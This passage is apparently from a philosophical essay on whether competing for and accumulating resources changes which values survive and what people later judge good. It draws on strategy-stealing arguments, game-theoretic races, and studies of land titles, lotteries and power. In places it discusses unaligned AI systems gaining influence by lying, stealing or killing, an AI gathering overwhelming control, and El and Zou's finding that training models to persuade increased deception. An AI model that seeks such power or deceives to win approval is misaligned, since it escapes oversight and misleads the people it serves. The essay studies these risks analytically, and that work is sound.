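Defenders can reply that restraint is worth more in people who could do otherwise. Francis could not have given up his father's wealth if his father had been a beggar. Gul and Pesendorfer's formula excludes this idea because they assume that adding an option nobody takes can never make a set better. If the community in the table gained more than 5 points from resisting expansion, it would be better off with the surplus than without it. This is a good answer for people who value restraint as a virtue, but somebody who wants to protect untouched moons gains nothing from humanity's struggle with temptation and bears the risk that humanity will give in.

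Perhaps a community could take the surplus and bind itself never to use it, but it is hard to make such a promise last. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagines a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants to convince the seller that he won't go above $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more. But the seller can find the third party and offer a modest sum to cancel the bet. A promise not to use the surplus has the same weakness, since a later generation with a galaxy's resources could pay almost anyone to release it from the promise. Schelling noted that bets with many people are more expensive to undo, so a treaty with hundreds of parties might last longer than a contract with one.

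Destroying the surplus would be more reliable, but the community would have to want to destroy it. In Gul and Pesendorfer's example, a woman picks her lunch restaurant in the morning, before the craving starts. A community that gathers first and binds itself later makes its decision after the temptation to expand has started. If that temptation is already strong enough, the community will expand instead of binding itself.

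A binding promise to decline the surplus also conflicts with the purpose of gathering it, because descendants lose the option that the surplus was supposed to preserve. A promise that people can revoke keeps that option open, but the temptation remains and rivals still have something to fear. Letting each community bind only its own share would reduce this conflict, because everyone else could still choose. That would satisfy people who want a modest life for themselves, but not people who think humanity as a whole should take less.

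The most persuasive reply is that a community with few resources may be unable to protect a modest way of life. The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, in the South Pacific, had long followed a law against killing in war. When Māori invaders arrived in 1835, the Moriori met and decided to keep to that law, and the invaders killed or enslaved them. The Amish also refuse to fight, but they live in a country whose police and courts protect them. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), for example, the US Supreme Court ruled that Wisconsin could not force Amish parents to send their children to school after the eighth grade.

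Danger of this kind gives people who want only a decent life a strong reason to gather enough to guard it, though not necessarily more. The danger does not come only from rivals who outgrow them. They would also want protection that frightens others as little as possible, such as courts and shelters, and might prefer somebody else to hold any power that could tempt them. They would then depend on their protector, as the Amish depend on judges and the friars depended on popes. A protector can withdraw its support, as John XXII did when he ended an arrangement that earlier popes had maintained for decades.

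## Does competing for resources favour some values over others?

People who rely on a protector may keep their way of life and still have little say in what the rest of humanity does. This is a problem for the premise of independence, the claim that gathering resources does not alter the values people later endorse on reflection. Humanity's collective verdict can change even if no individual changes their mind, because some people may enter the discussion with far more power than others. Suppose supporters of view A, on which more is always better, and view C, on which humanity should take less, start with equal resources. If A's supporters double their holdings ten times and C's supporters add nothing, C's supporters will own about a thousandth of the two groups' combined resources when the discussion begins.

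### Why a race might leave the balance alone

Christiano's strategy-stealing argument gives a reason to expect something better. He imagines that unaligned AI systems control 1 per cent of the world's resources and humans control the other 99 per cent. The humans could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI systems, and each group could copy whatever the AI systems do to gain influence. With 100 equal competitors following the same strategy, humans could expect to end up with 99 per cent of the influence over the long-run future.

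The argument depends on what Christiano calls the strategy-stealing assumption, that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous one that captures about as much flexible influence. "Stealing" is a term from game theory.

If people with any values could copy any strategy in this way, a race for resources would be neutral in the sense that each group would finish with the share it started with. C's adherents could gather resources as fast as A's and then leave them untouched, much as conservation charities buy land so that nobody will build on it.

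The mathematics comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In a unit-sum game, each player picks an action and receives a share of a fixed prize. The shares are never negative and always add up to 1. The game is symmetric if players who swap actions also swap shares. Taylor proves that in a symmetric game, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above 1, can expect at least (k − 1)/k of the prize if it knows the opposition's strategy. With k = 100, the humans can expect their 99 per cent. In the proof, she splits the coalition into teams the size of the opposition and has each team play the opposition's strategy independently. By symmetry, each team can expect as much as the opposition gets.

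The guarantee rises in steps, so a coalition with 60 per cent of the players can count on only half the prize. Minorities have no such guarantee. In another of Taylor's examples, each player names a number from 1 to k, and only those who name the most popular number share the prize. A majority coalition can pick a number at random and have all its members name it. If k is 1,000, everyone outside the coalition can together expect no more than a thousandth of the prize. The rules treat all players alike, but people with unusual values could still lose nearly everything to people with common ones. This is a serious gap in a defence that is meant to keep minority views open.

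Taylor also points out that the best way to gather resources depends on where an agent is. A country without oil can't get rich by exporting it. It would have to copy the way an oil exporter turns its own circumstances into wealth, and it is not obvious how anyone could work that out by watching.

### Values that spread more easily

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption might fail. Some concern engineering, such as the difficulty of building aligned AI at all, but several concern the values themselves.

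Values drift over generations, some more than others. People who gather resources will die, and their descendants may use the resources for something else, whereas an AI might pass its goal on unchanged to every successor. Among human groups, a sect that drills its doctrine into its children may keep using its resources to support that doctrine for longer than a community that encourages its children to think for themselves. However, preventing drift takes effort, and a group that doesn't mind what its descendants value can spend that effort on growth.

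Persuasion may also favour some values over others, because some values are easier to argue for and some people are willing to use arguments that others consider dishonest. A group could protect its members by limiting what they hear, but this is a poor option for people who think reflection requires open discussion.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training language models to win over an audience makes them less honest. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. Another language model played an audience of 20 characters, who chose between pairs of texts. The researchers then trained each model on the texts that most of the audience preferred. In a second version, the models also learned to predict what the audience thought of both texts.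 The table gives results for this second version. A further language model judged which texts were deceptive.

| Task and model | Wins against the untrained model | Type of deception | Share of texts before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
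| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |

Deception increased in five of the six cases, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. One trained model praised the soft silicone of a watch case whose description never mentioned silicone. But Llama's social media posts won more often and contained less disinformation, so honesty was not always a disadvantage.

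El and Zou's summary sets a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share beside a 22.3 per cent rise in disinformation, but the gain was Llama's and the rise was Qwen's, under different versions of the training. The percentages can also make small changes look large. The largest, a rise of 188.6 per cent, is Qwen's increase from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent of posts.

Real people, like the simulated customers, preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches, choosing them in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 per cent). The deception results were less stable. When El and Zou described the audience by traits such as age and income instead of by biography, populist language still increased in every case, but election disinformation did not change on average.

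Nobody in the experiment gathered resources or held a moral view, and the simulated audience had no way to check facts. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might notice fabrications and penalise them. The experiment still makes it plausible that competing for approval can reward deception that nobody asked for. A movement that refuses to embellish might then lose a few percentage points in each contest, while its rivals use what they win to reach a larger audience in the next.

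### Recklessness, threats and scruples

Taylor's theorem requires a fixed prize, but competitors can destroy the prize, which leads to two more of the failures Christiano describes. For example, a risky technology might have a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone and otherwise double its user's share of influence. A group with 1 per cent of the influence would raise its expected share to 1.8 per cent by using it. Humans with 99 per cent could copy the strategy, but they can gain at most one percentage point, so the gamble would lower their expected share to 90 per cent.

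Recklessness can be an advantage even when nobody takes the risk. Dai illustrates this with a game between two players, of whom at most one can win. The cautious player values her own victory at 3, her rival's at 2 and a disaster in which both lose at 0. Her rival values his own victory at 3 and everything else at 0. She moves first and can press a button, pass or surrender. Pressing the button ends the game, and whoever presses it has a 60 per cent chance of winning and otherwise causes a disaster. If she passes, her rival has the same three choices, and if he passes too, each has an even chance of winning.

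Her best move depends on what he would do if he got a turn. Pressing is worth 1.8 to him and passing 1.5, so he would press.

| Cautious player's move | What happens | Value to her |
|---|---|---|
| Press | She wins with probability 0.6, otherwise disaster | 1.8 |
| Pass | Her rival presses and wins with probability 0.6, otherwise disaster | 1.2 |
| Surrender | Her rival wins | 2 |

She surrenders, and her rival takes everything without touching the button. If she had his values, she would press and win 60 per cent of the time. If he had hers, both would pass and each would win half the time. So who gets the resources depends on what the players care about, even though they have the same moves. Better bargaining wouldn't help her, because no other result is better for both of them.

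Christiano has a similar worry about threats. A group that cares little whether the world survives can threaten to destroy it more credibly than people who love the world can, because rivals know those people would be destroying what they most want to protect.

One person who debated this with Dai thought that, if engineers solve AI alignment, the total would be close to fixed for anyone who mainly cares about resources in the distant future. If so, the button game would be a poor model of most of what happens after that. But Dai's argument doesn't depend on there being many such confrontations, because a single surrender can settle who owns the resources for a long time.

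Christiano also points out that an unaligned AI may be willing to lie, steal or kill to gain resources, and humans who object to these methods won't copy them. He thinks the effect is probably small. That is more plausible when courts punish theft, honest trade works nearly as well, and humanity as a whole is competing with a few AI systems, but less so when the competitors are human groups with very different scruples. Pacifists, for example, won't copy a group that gains resources by conquest, and people who object to acquiring resources at all won't copy any method of doing so.

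Small differences can also compound. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth, and one's grows by 2 per cent a year while the other's grows by 1 per cent because it spends more on helping the poor. The first will own 73 per cent of their combined wealth after a century and over 99 per cent after five centuries. Christiano suggested, in reply to a related point, that people who care less than average about the long term would suffer only a one-time loss of influence. This is plausible if they earn the same return as everybody else on what they set aside for the future, but not if they keep drawing on it. Dai replied that even a one-time loss could be harmful, since those people might decide on reflection that they should have cared more about the long term.

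### Racing for space

Competition can also waste resources without favouring anyone. In another of Dai's examples, two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Whatever they spend on the race is gone, and they divide the second galaxy in proportion to their spending:

score = (0.5 − own spending) + own spending ÷ total spending

If neither player spent anything, either could take the whole second galaxy by spending a tiny amount, so that wouldn't last. Each settles on spending 0.25, the point at which a player who spent slightly more would lose as much at home as it gained in the second galaxy. Each finishes with 0.25 at home and half of the second galaxy, 0.75 in total. If they had agreed to split the second galaxy peacefully, each would have had 1. But both lose the same amount, so neither player's values gain an advantage.

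The result changes if one player cares only about spreading and places no value on resources left at home, because that player spends the whole 0.5. The other player's best response is to spend about 0.21, which wins only 29 per cent of the second galaxy. Although the players began as equals, the spreader ends up with 0.71 of a galaxy and the other with 0.59.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who asked in a 2025 talk whether good values can survive competition, uses the name "locusts" for agents that burn resources in order to expand and don't regret it. He distinguishes waste that every competitor regrets, which they can agree to stop, from an advantage that comes from the content of somebody's values. Because locusts don't regret the burning, others have nothing to offer them in return for stopping. Carlsmith sets aside technical failures of alignment and supposes that AI systems can do nearly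 all the work for anybody. His concern also assumes that agents like locusts will exist and that burning resources faster lets them claim more. He regards the second assumption as an open question, which depends partly on the physics of travelling between galaxies.

*Space races* examines whether even a very aggressive species would leave most resources unused. Each increase in speed saves less time than the last. A ship travelling at 99 per cent of the speed of light covers a thousand light-years in about 1,010 years. At 99.9 per cent, it arrives nine years earlier but needs about three and a half times as much energy. Going to 99.99 per cent more than triples the energy again and saves less than a year. If spending more than 0.01 in Dai's game gained a player nothing extra, both players would spend 0.01, split the second galaxy equally and finish with 0.99, whatever their values.

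Dai answers that a competitor could spend the extra resources on more colony ships or warships instead of speed. The advantage of speed also depends on where the race begins. Civilisations from distant galaxies would meet somewhere in between, so a slightly faster one would gain only a little territory. But groups that all set out from Earth would be racing for the same stars, and arriving a year early could be enough to claim them.

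The best-known argument that competition in space selects for particular behaviour comes from the economist Robin Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). The paper assumes that colonists' values vary or can change, that colonies act independently, that nobody enforces property rights over unclaimed stars, and that expansion has gone on long enough for selection to take effect. If colonies at the front of the expansion each launch 100 ships and two survive to found new colonies, the number of colonies doubles. Some colonies could therefore send their ships earlier or faster, lose one more ship and still replace themselves. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new front. This continues until, on average, only one ship from each colony survives.

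Hanson's result mainly concerns the frontier, and he thinks large amounts of resources could remain unused behind it. He also quotes scientists who expected selection to work the other way. The astronomer Michael Papagiannis argued that only civilisations that replace material growth with other goals would survive the limits of their own star systems. If he was right, selection would favour people like C's adherents. But his argument applies best to civilisations that stay at home, because those that leave early could escape those limits.

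Bostrom was more worried about what competition does to the minds themselves. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), he considers a world in which nobody controls the direction of evolution and minds can be productive without the play, love or consciousness that make life worth living. Minds that spend time on such things could then lose out to minds that don't. Carlsmith is less certain, because even locusts would have to build spaceships and keep learning, and some good things, perhaps including consciousness, may come with the intelligence this takes.

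### Can coordination stop the selection?

In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson argues that the mix of goals and strategies on the frontier will depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. A treaty on space would have to take effect early. In *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), a message to Dai, Hanson explains that property rights would slow the expansion, and that the effort needed to catch anyone who slips ahead grows roughly exponentially with their lead. Dai thought other colonists in the same area would have to do the policing.

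A more drastic solution is a single holder of power. Bostrom (2006), in *What is a singleton?*, uses the term "singleton" for a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, such as a world government. He thinks a singleton could solve coordination problems that many independent agencies might fail to solve, but that it could be good, bad or neutral. An AI that gathered overwhelming control in order to keep humanity's options open would bring the world close to a singleton.

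A singleton could stop locusts from expanding, but people would first compete to become the singleton or to control it. That contest may reward the same recklessness and lack of scruple as the race to expand that a singleton would end. In Dai's button game, the player willing to risk disaster ends up in charge. Factions inside a world government would also keep competing for office and budgets, so selection could continue under different rules.

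*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, argues that a lasting dictator would not be bound by evolutionary forces, so society could go in many directions depending on what the dictator wanted. If learning what is good would motivate the dictator to pursue it, a dictator who preferred their existing aims could choose never to find out, and ending the competition would then have prevented the reflection it was supposed to protect.

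Forethought illustrates the trade-off with an invented example. A strong world government would remove a 1 per cent risk that terrorists will wipe out humanity with biological weapons. It would also entrench authoritarian control and reduce moral diversity, making the future 5 per cent less valuable. If a future in which humanity survives without this government is worth 100, rejecting the government has an expected value of 99, and accepting it has a value of 95. With a 10 per cent risk, the government would be the better choice, so the example supports comparing the dangers in each case rather than always preferring competition.

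### How early shares of power can last

Forethought rejects the idea that evolutionary pressure makes one kind of society inevitable, because future people will probably understand that pressure and be able to coordinate against it. But it thinks some distributions of power, values or institutions may become effectively permanent within the lifetimes of people alive today. This could happen when developers deploy AI systems that match human abilities, or when governments decide the legal rights of digital minds or allocate resources in space.

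Even a neutral competition produces a biased result if early shares persist. Suppose A's adherents start with 70 units of resources, B's with 20 and C's with 10, and every group's holdings grow tenfold. A's adherents still own 70 per cent of the total. Strategy-stealing would preserve this distribution whether it came from fair agreement, luck or conquest. Somebody who thinks each view deserves an equal hearing would have to change the shares before the competition or redistribute them afterwards, when A's adherents would be in a strong position to refuse.

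Even with equal shares, some views would use more of the resources than others. Forethought discusses the idea that very rich people run out of things to buy for themselves and spend the rest of their money on aims that have no natural limit. B's adherents, who want only enough for a decent life, would leave most of their share unused or give it away. Most of the resources used would therefore serve unlimited aims, which need not be good. Forethought's examples include building endless temples and collecting cosmic resources the way other people collect stamps.

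Forethought suggests several ways to keep an early distribution from becoming permanent. Governments could spread control of advanced AI among several countries and companies, write treaties that lapse unless their members renew them, and temporarily ban anyone from settling space or acquiring resources there. Someone who defends keeping options open could support all of these, but the ban would also apply to an AI gathering resources for humanity.

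## Does gaining resources change what people later judge good?

Even if competition left everyone's share unchanged, having ten times the resources could lead people to different conclusions about what is good. That would violate the independence premise more directly than a shift in the balance between groups would.

The most useful studies of whether gaining resources changes what people judge good are those in which luck decided who gained them. Comparing the rich with the poor can't settle the question, because people who care a great deal about money are more likely to get it, and wealthy people also differ from others in schooling and upbringing.

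### Titles, windfalls and shares

In 1981, about 1,800 families occupied wasteland on the edge of Buenos Aires, believing that it belonged to the state. The land was privately owned, and the province later passed a law to buy out the owners so that the squatters could have it. Eight owners accepted the money. Five went to court, and four of those cases were still open in 2004. Whether a family got a legal title therefore depended on whether a stranger accepted the province's offer, years after the family had chosen its plot.

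In *Property Rights and Beliefs*, Di Tella, Galiani and Schargrodsky (2004) surveyed the settlement in 2003, focusing on 313 households that had arrived before the owners decided. They also asked a sample of the general population the same questions.

| Belief | Squatters without titles | Squatters with titles | Buenos Aires in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can succeed without a large group behind them | 32% | 44% | 44% |
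| Money is important for happiness | 49% | 67% | 67% |
| People who work hard end up better off | 74% | 79% | 73% |
| Other people can be trusted | 30% | 41% | 48% |

The difference on hard work could easily be chance, but the other three differences are statistically significant. Those three stayed about the same when the researchers allowed for income, education and the size of the house, so the titles apparently did more than make families richer. The three researchers published the study in 2007 as *The Formation of Beliefs* and reported that an overall index of market-friendly beliefs was 20 per cent higher among squatters with titles.

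Some of these answers may accurately describe a family's situation. A family whose plot is still in dispute may need a large group behind it, and a family that has received its title has some reason to trust people. A family's situation less easily explains why a title should make money matter more for happiness. The answer about money comes closest to a judgement about what is good, and it changed the most.

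Money seems to change people's views less when it comes without a title. *Pocketbook Politics* (Brännlund, Cesarini and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 3,362 Swedish lottery players, taken between 5 and 22 years after the draws. For every $100,000 won, opposition to taxes on capital rose by 0.044 standard deviations. A winner of that amount would have paid up to $803 a year under Sweden's old wealth tax, so self-interest can explain the change without any shift in values. The survey found no detectable change in views on redistribution, hard work, or whether various kinds of behaviour are morally defensible. The margin of error on the moral questions makes an average shift of more than about 0.035 standard deviations per $100,000 unlikely, but a million-dollar prize could still produce a shift of about a third of a standard deviation.

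An earlier study of British lottery winners, Powdthavee and Oswald's *Does Money Make People Right-Wing and Inegalitarian?* (2014), found that winners shifted towards right-wing parties. But a large American experiment found that political preferences largely stayed the same. In *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior*, Broockman, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) compared 1,000 people on low incomes who received $1,000 a month for three years with 2,000 who received $50 a month. They found some evidence that the larger payments made people consider work more important. According to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*, recipients also felt about two points warmer, on a scale of 0 to 100, towards both their own racial group and others.

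Owning shares had larger effects than these, even though the sums were small. In *Valuing Peace*, Jha and Shayo (2019) studied 1,345 Jewish voters before the 2015 Israeli election and gave most of them the chance to trade Israeli or Palestinian assets worth $50 or $100 for up to seven weeks. They ran the political surveys separately so that participants would not connect them with the trading. Trading reduced the vote for parties sceptical of peace talks by 4 to 5 percentage points, from 36 per cent, and raised the vote for parties that wanted talks by 4 to 6 points, from 25 per cent. The effect on voting intentions was still there a year later.

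Margalit and Shayo ran a similar experiment with 2,700 adults in England, giving 1,560 of them £50 to invest over six weeks (*How Markets Shape Values and Political Preferences*, 2021). People who traded real company shares moved to the right on inequality, redistribution and the role of luck, according to VoxEU's *How financial markets shape social values and political views*. The shift equalled 11 to 14 per cent of the gap between Labour and Conservative voters, largely persisted for a year, and hardly depended on whether the investments did well.

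So owning assets moved Israelis to the left on peace and English people to the right on economics. These results do not show that wealth pushes everyone towards view A, on which more is always better. The English result is still awkward for the defence of option preservation, because participants came to look more favourably on the kind of activity they had just taken up. Support for letting people invest their national insurance savings in the stock market rose by about 7.5 percentage points, an increase of almost a third.

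### Power over other people

The AI would be gathering control as well as wealth, and people have long suspected that power changes those who hold it. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015), in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, tested this with real money. They appointed leaders at random and let them decide how much they and their followers earned. For every 5 units a leader took by abusing the position, the followers together lost 6. Leaders with more followers or more options to choose from took more of these harmful options. In a second experiment, with 240 people, all the participants had said what a responsible leader should do, and the leaders knew the group's answers. Honest people behaved better at first, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of power.

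This does not necessarily mean that power changed anyone's values. In the researchers' model, a leader gains from each extra unit taken but feels psychological discomfort at exceeding what the group considers fair. Suppose the gain is 5. If power reduces the discomfort from 7 to 4, a leader who used to refrain will start taking because she now minds it less. But if the discomfort was always 4 and she had never had the chance, she will also start taking once she gets it. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, but only the first is a failure of independence.

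Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019), in *Does power corrupt the mind?*, used the same game to separate the two. They made 177 students leaders of either one or three followers, with either three or four ways of dividing the money, and also measured how they reasoned about moral dilemmas. Leaders with the fourth option behaved more selfishly, but their moral reasoning did not account for it, so the extra option seems to have worked as an opportunity. Leaders with three followers reasoned less in terms of principles such as justice and the common good, but the evidence that this led to selfish behaviour was only suggestive. The way a student answers dilemmas during an experiment may also have little to do with what she would endorse after years of reflection.

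Much of the other research on this subject has not held up well. In 2012 Piff and colleagues reported that drivers of expensive cars were more likely to cut off other road users. *Social status and unethical behavior* (2023) describes two large, preregistered replications of their field studies, neither of which found that people of higher status behaved worse. A well-known finding that power makes people worse at seeing another person's point of view also failed in the one replication that FORRT's *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* records. Many such experiments create "power" by asking people to remember a time when they had some. In two of the three studies in *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?*, common methods like this did not make participants feel more powerful. Bendahan and colleagues avoided that problem by giving participants real power, so the failures don't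 refute their findings, but the failures are a reason not to rely heavily on a few experiments with students.

### Ways of making a living

What people do every day to gain resources may change them more than owning those resources does. The psychologists Thomas Talhelm and Xiawei Dong (2024) studied two state farms in northern China where the government had assigned people, more or less at random, to grow either rice or wheat. Paddy rice needs a lot of labour and shared irrigation, so neighbours have to coordinate, while wheat farmers can manage more on their own. The rice farmers were less individualistic, favoured a friend over a stranger more strongly, and were more inclined to group things by how they relate to each other rather than by category. These differences had appeared within about a generation.

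With only two farms, some other difference between them could explain the result. But the result bears on the earlier dispute about Rawls's primary goods, in which Kis contrasted a society of voluntary associations with one of inherited ties and open-ended duties. If growing wheat moves people towards the first and growing rice towards the second, then even a plan just to produce more food has some influence on which society they will prefer.

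Leibbrandt, Gneezy and List (2013) found something similar among fishermen in Brazil, where lake fishermen work alone and sea fishermen need a crew. The economists paid both groups to throw balls into a bucket, and let each man choose between a fixed payment per success and a larger one paid only if he beat an opponent. Lake fishermen chose to compete much more often. The gap appeared with years of experience, which suggests that the work made them competitive, although men who disliked working alone may also have quit lake fishing.

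The studies suggest that a windfall changes people less than a new way of life does. This is a conjecture, since the researchers measured different attitudes in different countries. If it is right, it helps the defence in one way, because people whose AI did all the gathering would be more like lottery winners than fishermen. They would not have to spend their own working days accumulating anything.

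### When the measure becomes the goal

Somebody still has to supervise the AI, and supervisors need to know how it is doing. *Value Capture* (2024), by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, describes how this can go wrong. A person starts with values that are rich and hard to put into words. She enters a setting that offers a simple version of them, usually a number, and the simple version takes over her thinking. For example, someone buys a step counter to get healthier and ends up walking around her kitchen at midnight to reach 10,000 steps.

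One of Nguyen's main examples is the ranking of American law schools, which the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied. Applicants used to have to decide whether they wanted a school that was good for corporate practice, legal theory or work with poor clients. After a magazine began publishing a single ranking, many applicants stopped asking this and assumed they wanted the highest-ranked school that would admit them.

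Value capture differs from ordinary bad incentives. A teacher who drills pupils for a test because her salary depends on the results may hate doing it, and will stop if the rules change, whereas one whose values have been captured thinks good teaching means good test results. Value capture also differs from the temptation a community with a surplus might feel, because that community is tempted to expand but still judges modest use to be better.

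Flexible influence looks unusually exposed to this. It is meant to serve values that nobody has yet worked out, so people gathering it have no finished goal to compare it with. They would, however, have plenty of numbers to track, such as energy output, computing power or the measures of empowerment that researchers already use to train assistants. A supervisor could measure an 8 per cent rise in energy output, but not whether humanity had come any closer to knowing what the energy is for. If schools, careers and public honours depended on energy output for a few generations, people might sincerely come to regard its growth as success.

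John Stuart Mill described the same change in *Utilitarianism*, observing that people first want money for what it will buy, and many come to want it for itself. But neither Mill's observation nor Nguyen's examples show how often this happens, and plenty of people earn money for decades and then retire happily. Simple measures also help strangers coordinate, and a hospital that counts infections will probably have fewer of them. The danger for option preservation is greatest if supervisors use one number for a very long time and nobody is responsible for asking what it is for.

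### No starting point free of influence

Defenders have a strong reply to this evidence. Poverty and fear also shape values, so leaving people in those conditions isn't neutral either. The Argentine study can even support the defence. The squatters with titles answered much as other people in Buenos Aires did, while those without titles gave unusual answers. Perhaps years under threat of eviction had distorted the squatters' views of money and trust, and getting a title removed the distortion.

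The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued from the 1970s onwards that people who grow up with economic security care more about self-expression and the environment, and less about material gain, than people who grow up without it. His evidence comes mostly from surveys, which are weaker than experiments. But if he is right, gathering some resources might turn people towards B, the view that we need only enough, or even towards C, the view that humanity should take less. People at R = 20 might favour A because they have never felt safe.

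This reply rules out the strictest version of the independence premise as a requirement, since no policy could meet it. Whatever humanity does with its resources, the people who later judge the result will have been shaped by the childhoods, jobs and dangers they experienced.

It doesn't follow that every influence is equally acceptable. A judge isn't disqualified by her upbringing, but she must step aside if one of the parties has been paying her, because the payment is connected with the question she has to decide. Gathering resources may be connected with the later question in the same way, since people will have to judge, among other things, whether gathering was a good idea and whether it should continue. The English investors became keener on investing, and the Swedish winners disliked the taxes that would fall on their winnings. Poverty can also bias people on this question, by making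 wealth look better than it is or by making them resent those who have it. A defender therefore needs the premise that people who reflect after gathering resources will judge at least as well as people who reflect without doing so.

### Telling learning from distortion

Some changes of mind are improvements. A doctor who stops prescribing a drug after reading that it harms patients has learned something. If she starts to think well of a drug after its maker hires her as a consultant, her new opinion deserves less trust, even if it happens to be correct, because being hired gave her no evidence about whether the drug works.

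One way to tell the cases apart is to remove the personal stake and see whether the opinion remains. In the Israeli experiment, people whose assets the researchers had sold before election day changed their votes at least as much as those who still held some, so they were not voting to protect their portfolios. They had also become more aware of the economic costs of conflict and more optimistic about what peace would bring. Jha and Shayo estimate that these changes explain about 30 per cent of the increased support for peace initiatives. That looks at least partly like learning, provided the new expectations were accurate. Still, people can keep an opinion after they lose the stake that produced it.

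The reverse check is to let people trade without a financial stake. Some of the English participants traded with fantasy money, and the researchers detected no change in their values. Others had real money that depended on the results of American baseball teams, and the change among them was smaller and statistically insignificant. The larger change apparently required both real money and real companies. One explanation is that people pay attention to the economy, and so learn about it, only when their own money depends on it. Another is that people who own shares like to think well of the system that pays them. The experiment, though carefully designed, doesn't rule out either explanation.

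The philosopher Bernard Williams held that people's acceptance of a justification for power over them doesn't count if that power produced the acceptance. If a government teaches every child that it is legitimate, their agreement as adults is no evidence that it is. Williams was writing about coercion, which gathering resources need not involve, but his reasoning also applies to the people in the earlier example who settled on view C at R = 20 and view A at R = 200. Their approval of gathering resources could count for more if they had an argument that would have persuaded them at R = 20.

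Mill thought the better of two pleasures is the one preferred by nearly everyone who has experienced both. People who grow rich have lived both without wealth and with it, but always in that order, so it would help to also ask people who were once rich and became poor. If both groups preferred the same life, that would be good evidence that they had learned something about it. If each group preferred the life it had ended up with, they had probably just got used to it. But losing money is itself painful, so a fair comparison would need people who gave it up willingly, and they are not a random sample.

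None of these tests is neutral between all views of the good. Most people would give little weight to a heroin addict's testimony that heroin is wonderful, even though he has tried it and they have not. An ascetic may likewise think that experiencing luxury damages a person's ability to judge it. Admirers of luxury will answer that she is afraid of what she might learn. People would have to settle part of the question they were postponing before they could decide who counts as a competent judge.

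### From individuals to a civilisation

The experiments changed the lives of a few people while the society around them stayed the same. A Swedish lottery winner still has the same parliament, newspapers and relatives, which may keep her values from changing. If all of humanity became ten times richer, its laws, schools and habits would change too, so the lottery results may underestimate how much wealth changes values. They may also overestimate parts of the effect, because some of it may come from the winner becoming richer than her neighbours.

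Small average changes in people's views can change a collective decision. Suppose 45 per cent of people would settle on view A if no resources were gathered, and gathering them raises this by 12 percentage points, about as much as land titles raised the belief that people can succeed on their own. View A would then win a majority vote it would otherwise have lost, although nearly nine in ten people would hold the same view either way. The change could equally favour B or C, and the outcome would still depend on whether resources were gathered.

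The researchers could see a difference because squatters with titles lived beside squatters without them. A civilisation that gathers resources as a whole has no such group to compare with, and after a century nobody alive will remember life at R = 20. Some communities could stay out of the gathering and serve as a comparison, much as some patients in a medical trial receive no treatment. The comparison would be rough, because these communities would still know about the wealth around them and people would have to choose to live in them.

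Findings about people are weak evidence about whether an AI's values would change as it accumulated resources. An AI has no testosterone, and owning something like a power station may not affect it. Training is more likely to change its values, as El and Zou's experiment with persuasive texts suggests. If an AI kept learning while it gathered resources, and was rewarded for succeeding, it might come to pursue that success as a goal.

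An AI that aims to serve what people want on reflection has to decide whose reflection to consult, even if its own aims are perfectly stable. If it asks people after it has gathered resources, their values may be a product of its own work. If it relies on a record of what people thought beforehand, it ignores whatever they have learned since, along with the opinions of everyone born later. It could consult both and treat any disagreement between them as an open question. The later group's satisfaction would then not be enough to settle the matter, though the AI still wouldn't know who was right.
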